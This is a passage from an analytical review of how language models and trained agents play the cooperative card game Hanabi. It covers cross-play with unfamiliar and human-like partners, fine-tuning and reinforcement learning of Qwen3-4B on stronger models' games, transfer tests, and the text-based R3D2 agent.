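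The score can also stay stable despite misunderstandings, because the new partners were much better players than a second GPT-4-turbo. If they had understood GPT-4-turbo as well as its own copy does, the team's score should have risen. With the level-4 agent, which averages 24 points when paired with itself, the score fell slightly. This might be because level-4 agents rely more on implied content than level-1 agents do, but three games are too few to establish this.

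Agashe and colleagues also tested cross-play in the cooking game Overcooked, using partners that imitate people. GPT-4-turbo outscored an agent trained to play with such partners in nine of ten combinations of kitchen layout and starting position, each tried once. But Overcooked players can see the whole kitchen, so they need a shared code much less than Hanabi players do.

### One stronger player in a weaker team

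Ramesh and colleagues had two language models play together with Mycroft prompts. Each team had one Grok-3-mini player and one to four o4-mini players. Averaged over all team sizes, the mixed teams scored about 13.0, compared with 11.3 for o4-mini and 14.9 for Grok-3-mini in self-play.

Ramesh and colleagues call this preliminary evidence that language models differ from traditional agents, whose scores drop sharply in cross-play. In their conference talk slides, they state more firmly that language models are "robust to different players". They also write that successively adding stronger players improves a team, but every mixed team had exactly one Grok-3-mini, so they didn't test that claim.

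Grok-3-mini's share of the turns can account for most of the gain. It takes half the turns in a team of two and a fifth in a team of five, averaging about 32% across the four team sizes. If each model contributed in proportion to its turns, the score would rise by 32% of the 3.6-point gap, or about 1.2 points. The remaining half a point is too small to be evidence that either model changed its play to suit the other.

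The two models were also not entirely unfamiliar partners, because both received the same strategy advice in the prompt and had probably trained on similar text. As far as anyone has reported, neither had trained on Hanabi with copies of itself, so neither had an obvious opportunity to develop a private convention that the other would misread.

### Robustness without adaptation

Agashe and colleagues contrast language models with self-play agents that "fail to adapt to unseen agents", but a player can do well with new partners without adapting to them. A level-1 agent trained with off-belief learning treats every past move as random, so it can't learn a partner's habits, however long they play together. Its score still changes by less than 0.1 points when its partner comes from a different training run. Hu and colleagues point out that people often adapt to each other and introduce conventions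 during a game, which their method doesn't capture.

An agent that reads hints literally struggles when its partner relies on a convention. The level-1 agent averaged only 10.83 points with agents that use rank hints to mean "play". But Agashe and colleagues chose partners trained with off-belief learning, whose hints make sense when taken literally, at least at level 1. A language model that reads hints literally and has no private convention would look robust with them too.

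The prompts make it unlikely that models adapt to an unfamiliar partner. GPT-4-turbo received the same prompts in cross-play as in self-play. They included only its partner's latest move, so it had no record of earlier moves that could reveal a habit. With Mycroft, a model could keep track of a habit only by repeatedly copying it into its notes.

Researchers could test for adaptation with a partner whose convention a model can learn only from the partner's moves. For example, they could write a program that follows either the colour rule or the rank rule from Hu and Sadigh's experiment, choosing the rule at random and not telling the model which one it is. The prompt would include a record of the partner's moves over several games, and the partner would switch rules halfway through without notice.

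| Player | First games | Later games | After the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads hints literally | Similar with either rule | No change | No change |
| Always assumes that colour means "play" | Good with one rule, poor with the other | No change | Good and poor change places |
| Learns the partner's rule | Similar with either rule | Improves | Gets worse, then recovers |

The switch also helps rule out general practice as an explanation, because a model that was simply getting better at Hanabi should not get worse after the switch.

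A model that learns well could work out its partner's rule within a single game. Suppose a colour hint points to a playable card 90% of the time under the colour rule and 30% of the time under the rank rule. Each time a hinted card turns out to be playable, the odds in favour of the colour rule triple. If the two rules were equally likely at the start, three playable cards in a row would make the colour rule 96% likely. The model might still not use this knowledge, since the models in the Rock, Paper, Scissors experiment often predicted their opponent correctly and still chose the wrong move.

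### DeepSeek-R1 with human-like partners

Human partners matter most in practice, but experiments with them are slow and hard to repeat. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, therefore built bots that play like people. They trained networks to imitate players in 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live, all of which followed H-Group conventions. Bots trained only by imitation lost all their lives in 66% to 76% of three-player games with copies of themselves. The researchers then improved the bots with reinforcement learning, penalising them for moving away from the imitated style, after which they lost fewer than 1% of their games.

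The finished bots still resemble the people in the data. In two-player games, the bots' top-rated move matches the human's move 63% of the time, and in one game the researchers analysed, 88% of the moves followed H-Group conventions. Nobody had yet tested the bots in games with real people, a test that Dizdarević and colleagues call the ultimate validation.

The researchers paired the bots with several trained agents and one language model. DeepSeek-R1, the language model, played once with only the rules and the current position, and once with a description of the H-Group's basic conventions, including save hints and the finesse.

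| Player paired with the bots | Two players: average (median) | Three players: average (median) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 (0) | 14.38 (18) |
| DeepSeek-R1 with conventions in the prompt | 9.91 (0) | 14.62 (18) |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 (22) | Not tested |
| Agent trained on a small set of human games | 12.76 (15) | 14.03 (16) |
| The bots themselves | 22.76 (23) | 20.86 (21) |

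A team that loses its third life scores 0, so a median of 0 means that DeepSeek-R1 and its partner lost at least half of their two-player games. With conventions in the prompt, the other games must have averaged at least 19.8 points to produce an overall average of 9.91. The pair played well when it survived, and its main problem was losing lives. People who played with Hu and Sadigh's agents without knowing the agents' rule showed a similar pattern, but they lost only one game in ten after reading the rule. DeepSeek-R1 had a much longer set of rules to apply, and it still lost at least half of its games with those rules in the prompt.

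These results weaken the claim that language models are robust to new partners. DeepSeek-R1 did much better in two-player self-play with the Watson prompt, averaging 14.2, partly because teams that lost kept their points there. But the level-4 agent, which had learned nothing from human games, averaged 21.04 with the same bots under the same scoring. It was therefore possible to score well with the bots without knowing their conventions.

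Dizdarević and colleagues ran only 100 games with DeepSeek-R1, compared with 1,000 for the other agents. When about half the scores are 0 and the rest are near 20, an average over 100 games has a standard error of about one point. The 4.5-point gain from the conventions in two-player games is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the 0.24-point gain in three-player games could easily be. DeepSeek-R1's small lead over the trained agents in three-player games is also uncertain.

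The three-player teams may have been easier for DeepSeek-R1 because it wasn't involved in every exchange. Some teams had two bots, which could understand each other's hints, and others had two copies of the model. In a two-player game, every hint passes between the model and a bot.

The prompt may also have contributed to the losses. The published rules for three players mistakenly give the team three hint tokens and eight lives, instead of eight hint tokens and three lives. Another line correctly ends the game after three lost lives, and the description of the position gives the right counts. If the two-player prompt contained the same mistake, it could have encouraged risky plays.

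This experiment doesn't test adaptation either. The prompt shows only each teammate's last action, so DeepSeek-R1 had little chance to learn the bots' conventions from their play. Its knowledge of them had to come from training or from the prompt.

### Games with real people

In the experiments in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), people played two-player games with partners they couldn't identify. Each partner was either a human expert with more than 500 hours of Hanabi experience or one of two specialised agents, neither of them a language model. Random usernames and artificial delays before the agents' moves helped hide which partners were human.

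Both agents did better than the experts overall. The experts had a clear lead only when their partner was another expert, and the agents tended to do better with less experienced players. Each group had few games, however. Advanced players mostly play with people they know and refine their strategies together after games, so experience doesn't guarantee success with a stranger. A fair test of whether language models lag behind people at playing with strangers would give both the same unfamiliar partners and the same number of games to learn from them.

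## What training on Hanabi games changes

The language models in the earlier sections had no reported training on Hanabi. Ramesh and colleagues also trained a weak model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on the games of stronger ones. This is the small non-reasoning model that treated its partner as able to see their own cards. Before training, it averaged 4.8 points out of 25 with the Sherlock prompt and 1.7 with the Mycroft prompt.

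### Imitating stronger models

The first method was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. The researchers took the examples from HanabiLogs, a dataset of 1,520 games with the exact prompt and response for each turn, and used only the games that o3 and Grok-3-mini had played with Sherlock. For each prompt, Qwen3-4B predicted the stronger model's response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and training adjusted Qwen3-4B to make the correct token more likely.

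Training on Hanabi games raised the average score by about one point, or 21%. The gain is uncertain because each version of the model played only 20 games, and it shrinks to 0.6 points when the researchers leave out the highest and lowest quarters of the scores. Teams of two and three improved more than larger teams, in which the model sometimes became overconfident and lost all its lives early.

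Imitation may have helped so little because the examples contain answers without the reasoning behind them. o3 and Grok-3-mini work through a position at length before they answer, but HanabiLogs doesn't include their chains of thought, as it does for DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen models. After training, Qwen3-4B wrote short answers in the same style, starting with a rating for every move, without first working through the position.

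### Learning from o3's ratings

The second method was reinforcement learning with HanabiRewards, a dataset of 560 games in which a language model rated every legal move from −1 to 1. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on about 6,000 examples from o3's games, using o3's ratings, first with Sherlock prompts and then with Mycroft prompts.

For each position, Qwen3-4B writes 16 answers and chooses a move in each. The reward for an answer appears to be o3's rating of the chosen move, since the researchers describe a high average reward as one close to 1. If Ben holds two playable 1s, and o3 rated the hint "1" at 0.9 and the hint "3" at 0.1, an answer that chooses "1" would earn 0.9 and an answer that chooses "3" would earn 0.1. The program then compares each reward with the average of the other 15.

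| Move chosen | Number of answers | Reward | Average of the other 15 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hint "1" | 4 | 0.9 | 0.26 | +0.64 |
| Hint "3" | 12 | 0.1 | 0.31 | −0.21 |

The program rescales these differences, then makes the text of the four better answers more likely and the text of the other 12 less likely. If all 16 answers had contained the same move, the differences would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the position. This method is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO).

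Qwen3-4B trains on separate positions from o3's games instead of playing games itself, so no partner responds to its hints. A hint earns a high reward if o3 rated it highly, whether or not a partner would have understood it. o3 also couldn't see its own cards, so the reward for playing a card reflects o3's estimate of how likely the card was to fit, even if it turned out not to. Ramesh and colleagues suggest that future ratings could come from a model that sees its own hand.

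### How much the scores rose

The slides from Ramesh and colleagues' conference talk give the average scores before and after reinforcement learning. The approximate values in the table are calculated from the differences reported in the slides.

| Model | Sherlock | Mycroft |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-4B after imitation | About 5.8 | Not reported |
| Qwen3-4B after reinforcement learning | 12.3 | 8.3 |
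| GPT-4.1 | About 8.1 | Not tested |
| o4-mini | About 15 | 11.3 |

Reinforcement learning raised the model's score by 7.5 points (156%) with Sherlock and 6.6 points (388%) with Mycroft. With Sherlock, the trained model scored 4.2 points (52%) higher than GPT-4.1, the best non-reasoning model. A summary of the study gives this lead as 88%, which matches 4.2 divided by the untrained model's score of 4.8, but the lead should be measured against GPT-4.1's score.

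The trained model's lead over GPT-4.1 also depends on the prompt. The GPT-4.1 models scored 2.4 points lower on average with Sherlock than with Watson. If GPT-4.1 itself lost about that much, it scored around 10.5 with Watson, only about two points below the trained model. The two models also played different deals, because Qwen3-4B's training data included positions from the standard deals.

Ramesh and colleagues emphasise that Qwen3-4B learned from only 160 games, while their lower-scoring MAPPO agents used about 1,600 times as many. But Qwen3-4B had already been trained on a large amount of text, and its Hanabi training included o3's rating of each move. The MAPPO agents had to learn which moves were good from the results of their own games.

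### A better opening

The clearest published change in behaviour comes from the imitation-trained model. Ramesh and colleagues gave it an opening position in which all the stacks were empty and the partner held a yellow 1 and a white 1. In the same position, the untrained model had pointed out two useless 3s. The trained model hinted "1", and on the next turn its partner, another copy, identified both cards as safe and played one of them. According to the researchers, the trained model reliably gives such hints early in the game and plays the 1s it learns about, which it rarely did before training.

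The new explanation has neither of the untrained model's two main errors. According to it, only 1s can be played on empty stacks, and the partner lacks the information to identify the yellow 1. This could mean the model has become better at tracking what its partner knows.

However, the trained model also writes that the hint "1" will point out "exactly one card", when the partner has two 1s. It puts the chance that one of its own cards is a 1 at about one in five. The correct figure is 13 in 45, or 29%, which the untrained model had calculated before choosing its bad hint. The trained model chose a better move but made mistakes about the position that the untrained model had avoided. We would expect this if it had learned the rule "start by hinting 1s" from the examples and then written a plausible reason for following it.

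The partner's reply doesn't require theory of mind either, because the literal content of the hint is enough to identify both cards as playable.

An opening rule could explain the whole one-point gain from imitation, but probably not the 7.5-point gain from reinforcement learning. The five 1s are worth only five points, so playing them more reliably can't directly account for all of that gain. The model must have improved at other things too, but these need not involve its partners. It might score much higher just by applying the rules correctly and no longer playing cards it knows little about.

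Researchers could test whether the model follows a rule by giving it the same opening but stating in the prompt that the partner already knows which cards are 1s. A model that considers what its partner knows should then choose another hint, so if it still hints "1", it is following the rule. Researchers could also pair the trained model with a different partner. If it has learned to predict how partners interpret hints, it should lose fewer points from misunderstandings than the untrained model.

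### Belief tracking without a reward for it

With Mycroft, the model had to keep its own record of what each player knew, but the reward depended only on the move it chose. A good move therefore earned the same reward whether or not the record was correct.

The model may still have become better at tracking, since an accurate record makes it easier to find a good move. But the notes it writes on one turn mainly help on the next, and each training example ends with a single move, so training gave little reward for saving facts that the model would need later. The model was also trained on prompts from o3's games, which contained o3's notes, while in a real game it has only its own.

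It is unclear from the scores whether tracking improved. The model scored 3.1 points lower with Mycroft than with Sherlock before training and 4.0 points lower afterwards, but its Mycroft score rose from 35% to 67% of its Sherlock score. Its answers also grew longer during the Mycroft training, which Ramesh and colleagues interpret as learning to reason more. Longer reasoning could improve the choice of moves even if the model's records were no better. Researchers could check whether the records improved by comparing those from before and after training with the engine's, entry by entry.

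### Tests outside Hanabi

Ramesh and colleagues also tested whether the reinforcement learning had improved the model at other tasks.

| Test | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Group guessing game, first run | 61.0% | 73.0% |
| Group guessing game, second run | 60.5% | 71.5% |
| Event questions, 64,000-token documents | 84.0% | 85.6% |
| Event questions, 128,000-token documents | 62.6% | 66.8% |
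| Event questions, 800,000-token documents | 37.2% | 43.6% |
| Following instructions, average | 30.9% | 31.5% |
| Competition mathematics, average | 48.7% | 50.0% |
| Competition mathematics, solved at least once in ten attempts | 73.3% | 73.3% |

(A token is a word or a piece of a word.)

In the guessing game, ten copies of the model each name a whole number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target within 50 rounds. The players don't know how many others are playing or what the others guessed. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. The trained model won 24 more of the 200 games in the first run and 22 more in the second. Differences this large are unlikely to be chance (p = 0.01 and p = 0.02).

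Ramesh and colleagues take this as evidence that the model has become better at cooperating. The game requires coordination. Suppose the target is 57 and each of the ten players guesses 5, for a total of 50. If everyone responds to "too low" by adding 1, the total jumps to 60. If everyone then subtracts 1, it returns to 50. The group can reach 57 if seven players add 1 and the other three stay at 5.

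A player might solve this by considering that the others have heard the same feedback and will probably change their guesses too. But a simple habit also works, such as making smaller changes after each reversal and sometimes not changing at all. Players never see what any particular partner does, so they can't form a belief about what that partner knows or intends. They also can't choose a message for someone to interpret. The game is therefore a weak test of theory of mind. A higher win rate could come from steadier adjustments or better tracking of earlier guesses.

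The event questions are multiple-choice, with six options each, and cover what happens in long documents. The gain was larger for longer documents, which Ramesh and colleagues attribute to the practice in tracking changes with Mycroft. But a keyword search first selected passages for the model to read, so it didn't have to keep a record of the whole document. The trained model may just have used the selected passages better. Comparing it with a version trained only on Sherlock prompts would show whether the practice with Mycroft mattered.

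The small gain in following instructions is within the margin of error. Performance in mathematics also stayed about the same, so the training doesn't seem to have damaged the model's other abilities. To show that any of the gains came from cooperation, researchers would need to train another copy of the model by the same method on a task without partners, such as solitaire, and give it the same tests.

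### A text-based agent with a small language model

*A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues, 2025) describes R3D2, the agent that plays with any team size. R3D2 also reads the game as text, but it learned Hanabi by playing with copies of itself. Its language component is two layers of TinyBERT, a small pretrained model that turns text into numbers and can't hold a conversation.

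Most earlier agents received each position as a string of bits and had a fixed set of outputs, one for each possible move. Adding a player changed the length of the string and the number of outputs, so an agent trained for two players couldn't play with three. R3D2 reads the position as text, so another player only adds a few lines. Its network encodes the position and each legal move separately, then combines the two to estimate how many more points the team will score. A memory component carries information from earlier turns.

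R3D2 scores far higher than the trained Qwen3-4B, even in teams of five, where R3D2's self-play score is lowest. In two-player games, it also does about as well with R3D2 agents from other training runs as with itself, although ordinary self-play usually produces private conventions. Sudhakar and colleagues attribute this to the text format. Swapping two colours throughout a position changes only a few words, so the agent can more easily treat both versions alike instead of giving one colour a special meaning. Text alone was not enough, however, because an agent that read text but kept the fixed list of moves did worse with unfamiliar partners than R3D2, though better than the version that read bits.

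R3D2 learned from fewer games when it started with TinyBERT's pretrained weights than when it started with random ones. It learned well only when training kept adjusting those weights. Pretraining on language therefore gave R3D2 a useful start, but most of its skill at Hanabi must come from playing.

The same researchers also tested larger language models. GPT-4 lost all its lives in every game after scoring about 3 points, while o3-mini averaged 12.0 with a detailed prompt, over only three games. LLaMA-7B, fine-tuned to imitate an expert agent, scored about 1 point. The researchers conclude that language models need to learn coordination to play well, but LLaMA may have scored poorly only because it trained on too few examples, at most 1,000. The much smaller BERT also scored about 1 point when trained on 10% of the full dataset or less (up to about 4,000 examples). With all the data, it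 reached about 9 points, and larger versions of BERT did no better.

Imitation left BERT far below the scores that R3D2 reached through self-play. A model trained to imitate good players learns mainly from the positions they reach, so it gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes. Qwen3-4B's reinforcement learning has the same limitation, because its positions also came from a stronger player's games. Ramesh and colleagues suggest continuing its training with self-play, which would give it that practice and make its rewards depend on whether a partner interpreted its hints correctly. But that partner would be another copy of the model, so the two could also develop a convention that other players don't share.
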